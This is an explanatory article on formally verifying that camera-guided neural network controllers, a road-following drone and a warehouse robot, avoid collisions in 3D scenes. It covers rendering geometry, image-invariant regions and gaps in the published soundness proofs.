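# Formal verification of camera-based neural network controllers against collisions in a 3D scene

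## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Formal verification of camera-based neural network controllers means trying to prove, with mathematics and computation, that a vehicle steered by camera images, such as a drone, warehouse robot or car, will not hit anything. A neural network, which is a function with many numerical parameters that engineers fit to example data, turns each image into a steering command. The proof is about a computer model of the vehicle and of the 3D scene around it (in the simplest case, a list of coloured triangles). It covers every starting position in a region, including those nobody has tested.

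One example is a small drone that follows a road. *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, 2023) models a commercial quadcopter whose camera delivers a colour image of 49 by 49 pixels about every 33 milliseconds. A neural network classifies each image as "left", "straight" or "right", and the drone flies that way until the next image arrives. Engineers had trained the network on pictures of roads, and the real drone had flown along several of them successfully. In the modelled scenes, trees stand beside the road and sometimes on it. The problem is how to know that the drone will never hit a tree.

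### The closed loop

Studying the network alone will not answer this. Each command moves the drone, the new position changes the next image, and the next image determines the next command. Engineers call this repeating cycle a closed loop. Write *p* for the drone's position, img(*p*) for the image the camera records there, *N* for the network and *f* for the motion over one 33-millisecond period. One turn of the loop is then

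*p*′ = *f*(*p*, *N*(img(*p*)))

and a flight is this formula applied again and again, each result serving as the next starting point.

The loop can correct errors or make them worse. On an empty stretch of road, a wrong "left" shifts the drone a little, and the next image may well produce a "right" that brings it back. Next to a tree trunk, the same mistake causes a crash. Whether a mistake matters depends on where the drone is and on everything that follows, so verification has to check the trajectory, the drone's whole path through space.

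The initial region is the set of positions where the drone may start, and the target region is the set it must reach. In most of the experiments by Habeeb and colleagues, the initial region is a cube with sides of one centimetre, and the target region is everything beyond a plane 9.5 metres down the road. A trajectory is safe if it reaches the target region without touching a triangle of the scene on the way. The scene safety problem, also called the reach-avoid problem, is to determine whether every trajectory from the initial region is safe.

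### Why simulation cannot settle it

Each simulation runs the loop on a computer from a single starting point. Simulated flights can't cover every starting point, because even a one-centimetre cube contains infinitely many.

Testing a fine grid of starting points cannot rule out collisions when a camera is in the loop, because neighbouring starts can behave differently. A digital camera rounds the positions of edges to whole pixels. As the drone drifts sideways, the edge of a trunk stays in the same column of pixels for a while and then jumps to the next, and at that jump the network may switch from "straight" to "left". Two flights that begin very close together can therefore pass a tree on different sides, or one can pass it and the other hit it.

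A 2023 experiment by Habeeb and colleagues illustrates how much simulation can miss. They divided the initial region into small pieces and picked a random point in each. They then ranked the points by how directly the network's command pointed towards nearby obstacles, and simulated flights in that order for 30 minutes. In seven of nine scenes the simulation found no collision. All seven did contain collisions, all starting from a one-centimetre cube. A search that moved whole regions of positions at a time found between one and twelve per scene within the same time limit, taking from 27 seconds to almost twelve minutes to find the first. In the other two scenes collisions were plentiful and plain simulation did better. It found the first within a second, and found 23 collisions to the region search's 8 in one scene and 15 to 3 in the other. The researchers designed the simulation baseline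 themselves, and a better sampler might have caught some of the rare collisions, but failing to find any would still not have proved that there were none.

Testing on real roads has the same gap and costs far more. Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, cite an estimate that guaranteeing a fatality probability of one in a billion per hour would take thirty billion miles of test driving.

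### The vocabulary of proof

Here, *verification* means proving that a model has no failures of a stated kind. For the drone, this means proving that no start in the cube leads to a collision with a tree. *Falsification* is a directed search for unsafe trajectories. It might, for instance, first try the positions from which the network steers towards the nearest trunk. If it finds a collision, the answer to the scene safety problem is "unsafe", but a search that finds none does not prove that the scene is safe.

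A verification method is *sound* if its verdict "safe" is never wrong for the model it was given. When a sound verifier returns "safe" for the drone, no starting point in the cube, simulated or not, leads the modelled drone into a tree. A program that always returns "don't know" is also sound, so we would also like the method to be *complete*, meaning that, given enough time, it always returns either "safe" or a genuine collision in the model. This can take a very long time. Both properties apply only to the model. If a tree is missing from the 3D scene, a proof about that scene can be sound and the real drone can still hit the tree.

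Much of the work in such proofs goes into constructing *over-approximations*, sets that contain everything that can happen and possibly more. Suppose the drone's possible positions after a few cycles form an irregular shape. If a box drawn around that shape misses every tree, then so does the drone, and the proof doesn't need to describe the shape exactly. If the box touches a tree, the drone may still be safe, because the contact may lie in a part of the box that the drone can never reach. Such a contact is called a *spurious collision*. The usual remedy is *refinement*, which means splitting the region into smaller pieces, drawing tighter boxes around the positions each piece leads to, and checking again.

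These boxes are typically *convex polyhedra*, solids with flat faces and no dents. A computer can store a convex polyhedron as a list of linear inequalities. In several of the 2023 experiments, the drone's starting cube is defined by 0.10 ≤ *x* ≤ 0.11 and 4.45 ≤ *y* ≤ 4.46, in metres, plus one more pair of inequalities for the direction along the road. If one command applies to every position in a polyhedron, the whole polyhedron moves the same distance in the same direction. Convex polyhedra suit this motion because the smallest convex solid containing the old and new positions also contains every point the drone passes through in between.

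A *constraint solver* can then check whether such a solid touches a tree. This is a program that takes a list of conditions on unknown numbers and either finds numbers that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. For the drone, the conditions describe a point that lies both in the space swept during this cycle and in a particular triangle of a tree. If the solver proves that no such point exists, it rules out infinitely many candidate points, which sampling cannot do. Habeeb and colleagues used the solver Z3 and the Parma Polyhedra Library, a software package for computing with polyhedra.

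### What a camera adds to the difficulty

Researchers have verified closed loops with neural networks, but mostly ones where the network receives the vehicle's position and speed directly, as a few numbers. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that the problem "remains largely open" when the network receives images instead. Part of the reason is the size of the networks, which would be a problem even without a camera. The camera itself creates two more difficulties.

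No simple formula links the drone's position to the image. A graphics program can compute the image from any given position. It discards the triangles outside the field of view, trims those that extend beyond it, projects what remains onto a flat canvas, rounds the corners to pixels and finds the nearest triangle at each pixel. Nearly every step distinguishes between cases, and a small movement of the drone can change which case applies. Because the program handles only one position at a time, it is of little direct use for reasoning about all positions in a cube. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022), a study of automatic aircraft landing, had already named the lack of a mathematical model for this link as a central challenge.

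Existing tools for verifying neural networks are not enough by themselves. Most prove something about the network's output for one input, such as an image, when every pixel may change by up to some small amount. But *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) points out that a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel of the image. A range of pixel values wide enough to cover this change would be too loose to prove anything. In terms of the formula above, a proof needs limits on *f*, *N* and img. Methods for limiting *f* and *N* already existed, so the hard parts were limiting img and combining all three limits without letting the errors accumulate.

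The other difficulty is stating the property to prove. "No collision" is a statement about positions, each given by three numbers. The drone's network receives 7,203 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for each of its 49 × 49 pixels, and none of them is the distance to the nearest tree. Verifying the network in isolation would require specifying which of all possible images call for "left". In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh and Misailovic (2021) consider the correctness of such networks "hard if not impossible to specify". A survey by Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of lane markings. It is unrealistic to define a lane marking by the colours of pixels, but easy to require that a lane detector produce the right distance between the car and the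 middle of the lane.

One way around this problem is to avoid defining correct images. The verifier instead runs the whole control loop on sets of positions and checks only whether any of those positions touch an obstacle. A network that mistakes a road for a river can still pass if it steers around the trees. This works only if the proof includes a model of how positions determine images, or at least commands.

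Such accounts vary widely, as do the guarantees they support. In the approaches that Mitra and colleagues survey, some researchers replace the camera and network with a table of how often the network confuses one situation with another on a set of test images, then use it to compute a probability of failure. The reliability of that probability depends on how representative the images are. Others write a "perception contract", a limit on how far the network's estimate may be from the truth. They fit the contract to collected data and prove the rest of the vehicle safe, assuming the network satisfies it. Another approach assumes the worst about the camera and network and derives which sequences of network outputs would still keep the vehicle safe. Learned image generators can also replace the camera, and simulation-based methods estimate failure rates statistically or monitor the vehicle while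 it runs. Finally, the proof itself can include the geometry of the camera and its surroundings. Santa Cruz and Shoukry did this for a runway, and Habeeb and colleagues for any scene made of triangles. This gives a non-probabilistic guarantee about the actual network, but it requires a complete description of the scene and heavy computation.

### Where the approach came from

The geometric approach had a forerunner in work on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) verified a lidar-guided robot on a two-dimensional map by dividing the map into regions where linear formulas describe the readings. Lidar readings change continuously as the robot moves, but because of the rounding in camera images, a sufficiently small movement usually leaves every pixel unchanged. In 2023, Habeeb,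 Nabarun Deka, Deepak D'Souza, Kamal Lodaya and Pavithra Prabhakar used this to divide space into image-invariant regions, sets of positions from which the camera records identical images. The network gives the same command for identical images, so a verifier can run the network once for the whole region and then move the region as one piece.

Their tool, AirVerif, could prove safety or find a collision in scenes with up to a few hundred triangle edges. In more complex scenes, computing all the invariant regions was intractable, and the tool often hung on a call to the constraint solver. In November 2024, Habeeb and colleagues published a coarser alternative, the interval image, which represents all the images from a region by storing the lowest and highest colour values for each pixel. This method can produce spurious collisions, which its tool, CamVerif, must check by refinement, but it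 made scenes with tens of thousands of edges feasible to analyse.

Habeeb's doctoral thesis at the Indian Institute of Science, *Reasoning about Safety of Camera-Based Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2024), brings the two methods together. Engineers keep retraining their networks as new data come in, and a safety proof for the old network does not automatically hold for the new one. The second half of the thesis therefore develops ways to measure how much two versions of a network differ, as a step towards extending the old network's proof to the new one.

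## The scene, camera, controller and motion given to the verifier

Proving anything about the loop formula *p*′ = *f*(*p*, *N*(img(*p*))) requires exact definitions of *f*, *N* and img. Habeeb and colleagues build all three from five inputs: a scene, a camera, a neural network, a matrix that turns the network's output into a velocity, and a sampling period. The verification problem also includes an initial region and a target region.

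### The scene

A 3D scene is a triple *E* = (*V*, *col*, *T*). *V* is a finite set of vertices, which are points with three coordinates in metres. The function *col* gives every vertex a colour, which is three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. *T* is a list of triangles whose corners all belong to *V*. The *x* axis points right, the *y* axis up and the *z* axis backwards, so *z* decreases as a vehicle moves forward.

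The scene description includes no sun or shadows, and a vertex has the same colour from every viewing direction. Curved objects have to be made of flat pieces. Habeeb and colleagues drew their scenes in Blender, an open-source 3D design program that can cut every surface into triangles. Their simplest road scene from 2023 has 24 vertices and 16 triangles, and the most complex has 286 triangles. For the 2024 experiments, they also converted part of London from OpenStreetMap, a public map, into a scene with 68,400 triangle edges.

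A much smaller scene from the 2023 paper is enough to show how the camera works. It has two green triangles that together look like an arrowhead pointing up. The left triangle has corners A = (0, 8, 100), B = (−2, 3, 100) and C = (0, 4, 100).

### The camera

The model is a pinhole camera, a dark box with a tiny hole in front and film at the back. Light from each visible point travels in a straight line through the hole to the film, where it forms an upside-down image. Computer graphics avoids the inversion by placing an imaginary canvas as far in front of the hole as the film is behind it.

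Five numbers describe such a camera: the focal length *l* (the distance from the hole to the film), the width *w* and height *h* of the canvas, and the number of pixels across and down. The model does not include lens distortion, blur or noise.

The drone's camera has a focal length of 35 millimetres and a canvas of about 25.1 by 18.7 millimetres, which give it a field of view about 39 degrees wide and 30 degrees high. The canvas is divided into 49 by 49 pixels. Ten metres ahead, each pixel covers a patch about 15 centimetres wide and 11 centimetres high, so a thin tree trunk is about one pixel wide.

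### How the model computes an image

Suppose the drone's camera is at *p* = (1, 5, 110), ten metres in front of the arrowhead. Computing the image, which graphics programmers call rendering, starts by expressing every vertex relative to the camera. A vertex at (*X*, *Y*, *Z*) gets the new coordinates

(*x*, *y*, *z*) = (*X* − *p*ₓ, *Y* − *p*ᵧ, *p*_z − *Z*)

The order of the last subtraction is reversed so that *z* becomes the depth, the distance ahead of the camera.

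Next the program discards every triangle outside the field of view. The visible space is an endless four-sided pyramid with its tip at the camera, and a point lies inside it when

−(*w*/2*l*)·*z* ≤ *x* ≤ (*w*/2*l*)·*z*,  −(*h*/2*l*)·*z* ≤ *y* ≤ (*h*/2*l*)·*z*,  *z* ≥ 0

A large triangle can cut across the pyramid with all three corners outside it, so testing only the corners is not enough. Every point of a triangle is a weighted average of the corners, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The triangle is at least partly visible exactly when some choice of weights gives a point that satisfies the inequalities, and a constraint solver can decide whether such weights exist.

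If a triangle lies partly outside the pyramid, the program clips it, which means cutting off the part outside. In the example, the upper limit of the view at a depth of ten metres is *y* = 2.67, and corner A is at *y* = 3, so the program cuts off the tip at A. This creates two new corners, P on side AB and Q on side AC. The remaining shape has four corners, so the program splits it into two triangles. Each new corner gets a colour between those of the two corners at the ends of the side it lies on.

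Then comes projection onto the canvas. A point at (*x*, *y*, *z*) lands at

(*l*·*x*/*z*, *l*·*y*/*z*)

This follows from similar triangles. The line from the camera to the point rises by *y* over a distance *z*, so over the shorter distance *l* it rises by *l*·*y*/*z*. Distant objects appear smaller because their height is divided by the depth *z*.

The program finds the pixel that contains a projected corner by dividing the corner's canvas coordinates by the pixel width and height and rounding down. For the drone's camera, a pixel is 0.512 millimetres wide and 0.381 millimetres high.

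| Corner | In camera coordinates (m) | On the canvas (mm) | Pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 3, 10) | outside the view | none |
| B | (−3, −2, 10) | (−10.5, −7.0) | (−21, −19) |
| C | (−1, −1, 10) | (−3.5, −3.5) | (−7, −10) |
| P | (−1.13, 2.67, 10) | (−3.97, 9.33) | (−8, 24) |
| Q | (−1, 2.67, 10) | (−3.5, 9.33) | (−7, 24) |

Pixels are numbered from the centre of the canvas. The formula strictly requires an even number of pixels in each direction, so that the centre falls where four pixels meet. With 49 pixels in each direction, a program has to shift the grid by half a pixel. The table omits this shift.

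To fill the triangle, the program first moves each projected corner to the top-left corner of the pixel that contains it, then fills the triangle between the moved corners. Ordinary graphics programs fill the projected triangle itself. Corner C, for instance, moves from (−3.5, −3.5) to (−3.58, −3.43) millimetres. A pixel belongs to the filled area if its centre lies inside the moved triangle.

The colour of a filled pixel is a weighted average of the colours at the triangle's three corners. To find one corner's weight, the program forms a smaller triangle from the pixel's centre and the other two corners, then divides its area by the area of the whole triangle. The closer the centre is to a corner, the larger that corner's weight. The program averages the corners' depths with the same weights to get the pixel's depth.

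Several triangles often cover the same pixel, for example when a tree stands in front of a house. The program keeps the colour of the triangle with the smallest depth at that pixel. If two depths are equal, it uses the triangle that comes earlier in the list. Pixels that no triangle covers get a fixed background colour.

### Why the corners move to the pixel grid

Suppose the camera drifts a few centimetres and the projection of corner C shifts but stays within pixel (−7, −10). The moved corner then does not change. If the projections of the other corners also stay within their pixels, the same pixels are filled as before. Because the fill pattern depends only on which pixels the corners fall in, a verifier can describe image-invariant regions by conditions on corners alone.

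Ordinary renderers lack this property. As Scratchapixel's *The Rasterization Stage* explains, the usual method tests each pixel's centre against the projected triangle itself. A long slanting side can therefore cross a pixel's centre and change the image while both its ends stay in the same pixels. Describing the positions that produce identical images would then require tracking every pixel centre near every side. Graphics hardware also rounds corner positions, but much more finely. For one drawing mode, Microsoft requires steps of 1/256 of a pixel.

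For triangles wholly in view, the nearest surface at each pixel stays the same as the camera moves, as long as the triangles' corners stay in their pixels. This is because the weights stay the same, sideways and vertical movements change no depths, and a forward movement reduces all depths by the same amount. Clipped triangles need more care, because corners such as P and Q slide along the sides of the triangle as the camera moves.

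Moving a corner to the pixel grid makes the image less accurate, because it can displace the corner by almost a whole pixel. For the drone, that is up to 15 centimetres sideways on an object ten metres away. If the left and right sides of a distant trunk fall in the same column of pixels, the moved triangles collapse to a line and the trunk vanishes from the image. An ordinary renderer can also lose a thin trunk, when it falls between pixel centres. The verifier still treats the vanished trunk as an obstacle, because it checks for collisions against the original triangles. However, the network receives the slightly distorted images, so a proof covers its behaviour on those images, which can differ near every edge from what a standard graphics program would produce at the same position.

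### The network and the matrix

The drone's network takes the 7,203 colour values of one image as input. Its first three layers are convolutional, meaning that each slides small filters over its input and records how strongly every patch matches each filter. After each of these layers, the network shrinks the result by keeping only the largest value in every small block. Two fully connected layers follow, in which every output depends on all the inputs. The first produces 200 numbers, and the second produces three scores, for "left", "straight" and "right".

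In the 2023 paper the network ends with a softmax, which converts the scores into probabilities, and in the 2024 paper it ends with an argmax, which picks the highest score. If probabilities of 0.6 for "left" and 0.4 for "straight" went into the matrix unchanged, the drone would fly in a direction between the two, and the number of possible directions would be enormous. Both papers describe the output as one of three commands, so the argmax better describes the controller.

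With an argmax, the output is (1, 0, 0) for "left", (0, 1, 0) for "straight" or (0, 0, 1) for "right". Multiplying the matrix *M* by such a list simply selects one of its columns, and that column is the velocity. Here are the drone's three columns, for turns of 30 degrees:

| Velocity | left | straight | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* (to the right) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *y* (up) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *z* (backwards) | −0.87 | −1 | −0.87 |

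The entries are the sine and cosine of 30 degrees. Habeeb and colleagues print the bottom row with plus signs, but their drone flies towards negative *z*, so those signs must be negative in the scene's coordinates. The middle row is zero because the drone never climbs or descends.

### The motion law

During one sampling period, which the model writes as *τ*, the velocity does not change. The drone therefore moves in a straight line, and its new position is its old position plus the period times the velocity:

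*p*′ = *p* + *τ* · *M* · *N*(img(*p*))

The drone in this model has no inertia, so it takes up its new velocity at once. The model also leaves out wind and any delay between taking the picture and acting on it. The word "turn" is a little misleading, because the drone moves off at an angle of 30 degrees while its camera keeps facing straight down the road.

If the entries of the matrix are in metres per second, the drone flies at one metre per second. In 33 milliseconds it covers 3.3 centimetres on the command "straight", and 2.9 centimetres forward and 1.7 to the side on a turn. The experiments seem to have used much longer steps. In the 2024 results of Habeeb and colleagues, the verifier needed only 12 successive regions to cover the 10.5 metres to the target in the simplest scene, so each step must have been most of a metre. With a new image every 33 milliseconds, the drone would be flying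 at more than 25 metres per second.

The real drone was far slower than the modelled one. It comes from a project on fast flight without satellite navigation, which had to run a neural network on a small onboard computer. Prakash, Murti and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing DNN Architectures for High Speed Autonomous Navigation in GPS Denied Environments*, removed most of the connections from existing networks and reached speeds of up to 4 metres per second on an ODROID XU4, the type of board the drone carries. At that speed and at 30 images per second, a drone flies about 13 centimetres between images. In a model with steps of almost a metre, the network has far fewer chances to make or correct a mistake, so a proof for the long steps does not directly apply to the short ones.

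### The safety problem, stated exactly

The initial region *Init* is a convex polyhedron. In the 2023 experiments, the cubes all start at *z* = 194.5, with *x* at 0.1, −0.95 or 2.5 metres across the road. The target region *Tgt* is everything with *z* ≤ *t*, where *t* is 185 for a target 9.5 metres down the road.

A trajectory is a sequence of positions *p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂, … that starts in *Init* and follows the motion law from each position to the next. It is safe if there is a number *i* such that

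- *p*ᵢ lies in *Tgt*, and
- none of the straight segments from *p*₀ to *p*₁, from *p*₁ to *p*₂, and so on up to *p*ᵢ, touches a triangle of the scene.

Checking the segments, and not just their endpoints, catches collisions with thin walls that the drone would cross between two images. The check ignores collisions after the drone reaches the target, so a trajectory counts as safe even if the drone passes the plane at *z* = 185 and hits a tree a metre later.

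In this notation, a vehicle is (*C*, *N*, *M*, *τ*), where *C* is the camera. The scene safety problem is whether all the vehicle's trajectories from *Init* in the scene *E* are safe. CamVerif takes the network in ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks; the scene in Universal Scene Description, a file format for 3D graphics; and the two regions as inequalities.

### What the model assumes

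Several simplifications make the problem tractable, and real roads break most of them.

The camera always faces along the negative *z* axis, so converting to camera coordinates requires only subtraction. If the vehicle could rotate, its state would consist of six numbers, three for position and three for angles, and the image would depend on its heading as well as its position. Habeeb and colleagues sketch a way to include rotation. If each command turns the vehicle by an amount that does not depend on its position, all the positions in an image-invariant region still share one heading, and the calculation needs only a more general change of coordinates. They did not implement this in 2023, and the 2024 paper still lists orientation as future work.

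The vehicle is modeled as a single point for convenience, and according to Habeeb and colleagues the method extends easily to a vehicle shaped like a polyhedron. This simplification can miss collisions, because a point fits through gaps far narrower than the drone. Until the model includes the vehicle's body, a safety margin has to be added another way, for instance by drawing the trees thicker than they are, which would also change the camera images.

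Both papers assume that nothing in the scene moves and leave moving obstacles to future work. Otherwise, the image would depend on time as well as on the drone's position *p*, and could not be written as img(*p*).

The network chooses among finitely many commands, so a region of positions can move in only a few ways in each period (three for the drone), and a verifier can follow each of them. Many real controllers instead output a steering angle from a continuous range, so a verifier would have to follow all the possible directions at once.

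The vehicle is assumed to make some minimum progress in every cycle. Formally, there is a positive constant *c* such that the *z* component of the velocity is always below −*c*. The drone satisfies this because it moves forward at 0.87 of its full speed even when turning. The assumption guarantees that the search ends, since a flight of 9.5 metres at no less than 2.9 centimetres per cycle takes at most about 330 cycles. It also rules out vehicles that hover, reverse or brake to a halt, although one would want a car to brake in front of an obstacle.

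The target lies beyond a plane perpendicular to the direction of travel. Because progress is guaranteed, a drone that never hits anything must eventually reach the target, so the verifier only has to check for collisions. If the target were a landing pad, the drone could fly past it, and the verifier would have to prove arrival separately. Another advantage of the plane is that the part of a convex polyhedron that has not yet crossed it is still a convex polyhedron, whereas cutting a box out of the polyhedron could leave a dent or a hole.

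The assumption of straight-line motion is easier to relax. Habeeb and colleagues note that for more realistic motion, a verifier could compute an over-approximation of the positions after each period and continue from there, but it might then report collisions that cannot actually happen.

### The warehouse robot

The second vehicle, which Habeeb and colleagues added in 2024, is a robot that follows a yellow line on a warehouse floor. Its camera and motion are similar to the drone's, but its network is slightly smaller, with two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and an argmax. The five warehouse scenes have between 8,334 and 50,376 edges, and some floors have two tracks, one for each direction of travel.

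Unlike the drone, the robot exists only in simulation. Habeeb and colleagues modelled a warehouse, rendered images of it, labelled them by hand and trained the robot's network on them. The drone's network learned from pictures of roads but then had to steer using scenes drawn with a few dozen or a few hundred coloured triangles, so a collision in one of those scenes may be due more to the drawing than to the drone. The robot's training and verification images are of the same kind, which makes its results a cleaner test of the method, though they don't show how the network would perform in a real warehouse.

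A warehouse also suits the assumptions better than a road does. The robot always works in the same building, so its owner could plausibly build an accurate 3D model of it once and reuse it. But the objects inside may shift a little from day to day, and each new arrangement counts as a different scene that needs its own proof.

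## Regions from which the camera records the same image

An image-invariant region is a set of camera positions that share one image. In the notation of the loop formula, a set *X* is an invariant region around a position *p* if it contains *p* and img(*q*) = img(*p*) for every position *q* in *X*. The region need not be the largest such set, and even a single point qualifies. A verifier may therefore use smaller regions if they are easier to compute. It will need more of them, but this will not make its verdict wrong.

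### One run of the network for a whole region

Identical images produce identical commands, so the verifier needs to run the network only once, at any point in the region, before applying the motion law to the whole region.

The verifier can treat the network as a black box that takes an image and returns a command. It can run the same software as the drone, which reproduces any rounding errors in the network's arithmetic. The network can have any number of layers, but it must be deterministic and have no memory of earlier images. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* uses lidar regions within which the readings vary, so its verifier has to analyse the network too.

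### Keeping one vertex in its pixel

Computing an invariant region starts with a single vertex. Let the vertex be at (*x*, *y*, *z*) and the camera at (*x*′, *y*′, *z*′), with the vertex in view. As before, *l* is the focal length, and *pw* and *ph* are the width and height of a pixel on the canvas. The vertex falls in pixel column *a* exactly when

*a* ≤ *l*(*x* − *x*′) / (*pw*·(*z*′ − *z*)) < *a* + 1

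and in row *b* when

*b* ≤ *l*(*y* − *y*′) / (*ph*·(*z*′ − *z*)) < *b* + 1

The unknowns here are the camera's coordinates. They appear in a fraction, which is awkward for software that handles only linear inequalities. But the depth *z*′ − *z* is positive, so multiplying through by *pw*·(*z*′ − *z*)/*l* is allowed and removes the fraction:

*x* − (*a* + 1)(*pw*/*l*)(*z*′ − *z*) < *x*′ ≤ *x* − *a*(*pw*/*l*)(*z*′ − *z*)

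The row condition becomes a similar pair for *y*′. Together, these four linear inequalities describe a convex polyhedron of camera positions.

At any fixed depth *d* = *z*′ − *z*, the allowed positions fill a rectangle with width (*pw*/*l*)·*d* and height (*ph*/*l*)·*d*. For the drone's camera, this rectangle is about 14.6 by 10.9 centimetres when the vertex is ten metres ahead, and 1.5 by 1.1 centimetres when it is one metre ahead. A higher resolution also shrinks the rectangle. If the same canvas had 1920 by 1080 pixels, the rectangle at ten metres would be about 3.7 by 4.9 millimetres.

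The four planes that bound these positions all pass through the vertex, because at depth zero the upper and lower limits on *x*′ are both *x*, so the allowed positions form a four-sided pyramid with its tip at the vertex, opening towards the camera. Habeeb and colleagues explain this with "pixel torches", where each pixel sends a beam of light out of the camera through its own small rectangle on the canvas. The camera can move freely as long as the same beam still hits the vertex. A beam is narrow near its source, so the camera has less room to move when it is closer to the vertex.

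### The region for one triangle

A triangle completely in view produces the same image as long as each of its vertices stays in the same pixel. Its invariant region is the intersection of three pyramids, one for each vertex.

One of the triangles that Habeeb and colleagues use as an illustration has vertices (−1, 6, 180), (2, 6, 180) and (2, 1, 180). Put the drone's camera at (0.10, 4.45, 194.5), a corner of its starting cube and 14.5 metres from the triangle. In the plane *z*′ = 194.5, and again leaving out the half-pixel shift, the inequalities give these limits:

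| Vertex | Pixel | Allowed *x*′ (m) | Allowed *y*′ (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 6, 180) | (−6, 9) | 0.060 to 0.272 | 4.422 to 4.579 |
| (2, 6, 180) | (8, 9) | 0.092 to 0.304 | 4.422 to 4.579 |
| (2, 1, 180) | (8, −22) | 0.092 to 0.304 | 4.315 to 4.473 |
| All three | | 0.092 to 0.272 | 4.422 to 4.473 |

Each vertex alone allows a rectangle of 21.2 by 15.8 centimetres. The rectangles overlap in a region 18.0 centimetres wide but only 5.1 centimetres high. The drone's one-centimetre starting cube fits inside this region, so if this triangle were the whole scene, one run of the network would determine the first command for every starting position.

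As the camera moves forward, the region narrows, partly because each vertex's rectangle shrinks in proportion to the depth. The rectangles also move apart, because the triangle grows in the image and its corners spread outwards. In the example, the overlap disappears after about 15 centimetres. By then the top and bottom corners are 32 pixel heights apart on the canvas, which is too far apart for them to lie in rows 9 and −22.

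Habeeb and colleagues describe the region as a frustum, a pyramid with its tip cut off. That shape fits the part in front of the camera here, but the same inequalities also limit how far the region extends behind the camera. As the camera moves back, the triangle shrinks in the image until its corners are too close together to stay in their original pixels. This region is tallest about 14.8 metres from the triangle, ends 15.3 metres from it, and is slightly less than a metre long.

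The calculation stays the same with more triangles, and the region is the overlap of the pyramids of all the vertices in the camera's field of view, including those hidden behind something nearer. When a hidden vertex moves to another pixel, the image may not change, but the formula starts a new region anyway. In a city scene, where the nearest buildings hide most of the others, this could make the regions much smaller than they need to be.

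### Triangles that extend beyond the view

When the program clips a triangle, the new corners at the edge of the view also have to stay in their pixels. Habeeb and colleagues therefore define the region around *p* as all positions *q* that meet two sets of conditions:

- Every vertex in view from *p* is in view from *q* and falls in the same pixel, and every vertex out of view from *p* is out of view from *q*.
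- Every side of a triangle crosses the same faces of the viewing pyramid from *q* as from *p*, and each crossing point falls in the same pixel.

The crossing point moves when the camera moves, so at first sight its condition looks harder to handle than the others. It turns out to be linear as well. Take the top face of the viewing pyramid, which rises by *k* = *h*/(2*l*) for each metre of depth, where *h* is the height of the canvas. A side runs from (*x*₀, *y*₀, *z*₀) to (*x*₁, *y*₁, *z*₁), and the cut lies at some fraction *s* of the way along it. Solving for that fraction gives

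*s* = ((*y*₀ + *k*·*z*₀) − (*y*′ + *k*·*z*′)) / ((*y*₀ + *k*·*z*₀) − (*y*₁ + *k*·*z*₁))

The denominator in the formula for the cut's position depends only on the scene and the lens. The camera's coordinates appear only in the numerator and are never multiplied together. The cut's position therefore changes linearly with the camera's position, and substituting it into the pixel condition again gives linear inequalities. A cut at the top of the view always lands in the top row of pixels, so only its column can change.

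Habeeb and colleagues give the solver a longer version of these conditions, with the position of each cut as an extra unknown. A vertex can be out of view on any side of the viewing pyramid, so the positions that keep it out of view do not form a convex set. Requiring the vertex to stay beyond the same face would make the set convex but would produce more and smaller regions.

### Does the theorem hold?

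Habeeb and colleagues prove that the positions meeting these conditions form an invariant region. Each vertex and cut point falls in the same pixel from *p* as from *q*, so the camera model computes the same image for both positions.

This is correct if the image depends only on those pixels. But the image also depends on the corners' colours and on which triangle is nearest at each pixel, so both need checking.

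For triangles completely in view there is no problem. Their corners are vertices of the scene, whose colours never change. The nearest surface does not change either, as a short calculation confirms. If *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are the weights of the triangle's three corners at a given pixel, which are the same from *p* and *q*, the triangle's depth there is

*w*₁(*z*′ − *z*₁) + *w*₂(*z*′ − *z*₂) + *w*₃(*z*′ − *z*₃) = *z*′ − (*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + *w*₃*z*₃)

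because the weights add up to 1. When the program compares two triangles, *z*′ appears in both depths and cancels, so the theorem holds.

When a triangle is clipped, the image can change even if all the conditions hold, because a cut point can slide along its side and change colour without leaving its pixel. In the arrowhead scene, the top of the view from (1, 5, 110) cuts side AB of the left triangle 6.7% of the way from A to B. If the camera rises by five centimetres, the cut moves to 5.7% of the way. Every corner of the triangle is still in its old pixel, so all the conditions hold. Both ends of the side are the same green, and the image does not change. But if A had a green value of 255 and B a green value of 0, the green value at the cut would rise from 238 to 241, and the pixels near it would also change.

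Depths have a similar problem. When a drone's camera is 4.5 metres above a flat road, the bottom of its view meets the road 16.9 metres ahead, wherever the drone is. If the drone flies forward one centimetre, every vertex of the scene comes one centimetre closer, but the cut point at the bottom of the view is still 16.9 metres away. The road's depth at a pixel then changes by a different amount from the depth of a tree standing on it, and *z*′ no longer cancels. Where the two depths are almost equal, such as at the foot of the trunk, a pixel could change from road to tree within what should be a single region.

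The 2023 proof doesn't address either effect. In their 2024 paper, Habeeb and colleagues state that new corners get interpolated colours. When they compute interval images, they also let the depth of a cut point vary within a region, which handles depth for the newer method. However, the same calculation gives every pixel of a triangle the colour of one of its vertices, which is exact only if the triangle has a single colour. Their written soundness proof assumes "for convenience" that the triangle is completely in view, so the published proofs do not fully cover clipped triangles. If every triangle has one colour, the colour problem disappears, but the depth problem can still affect the older method.

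A proof should not depend on the assumption that a shift of three shades in a few pixels won't change the controller's output from "straight" to "left", even though such a change seems unlikely. This gap looks fairly easy to close. The depth of a clipped triangle at a given pixel is a linear function of the camera's position, so requiring one triangle to stay in front of another adds just one more linear inequality to the region. Colours also change linearly until the program rounds them to whole numbers. A verifier could split the region wherever a rounded colour changes, although this could produce many more regions.

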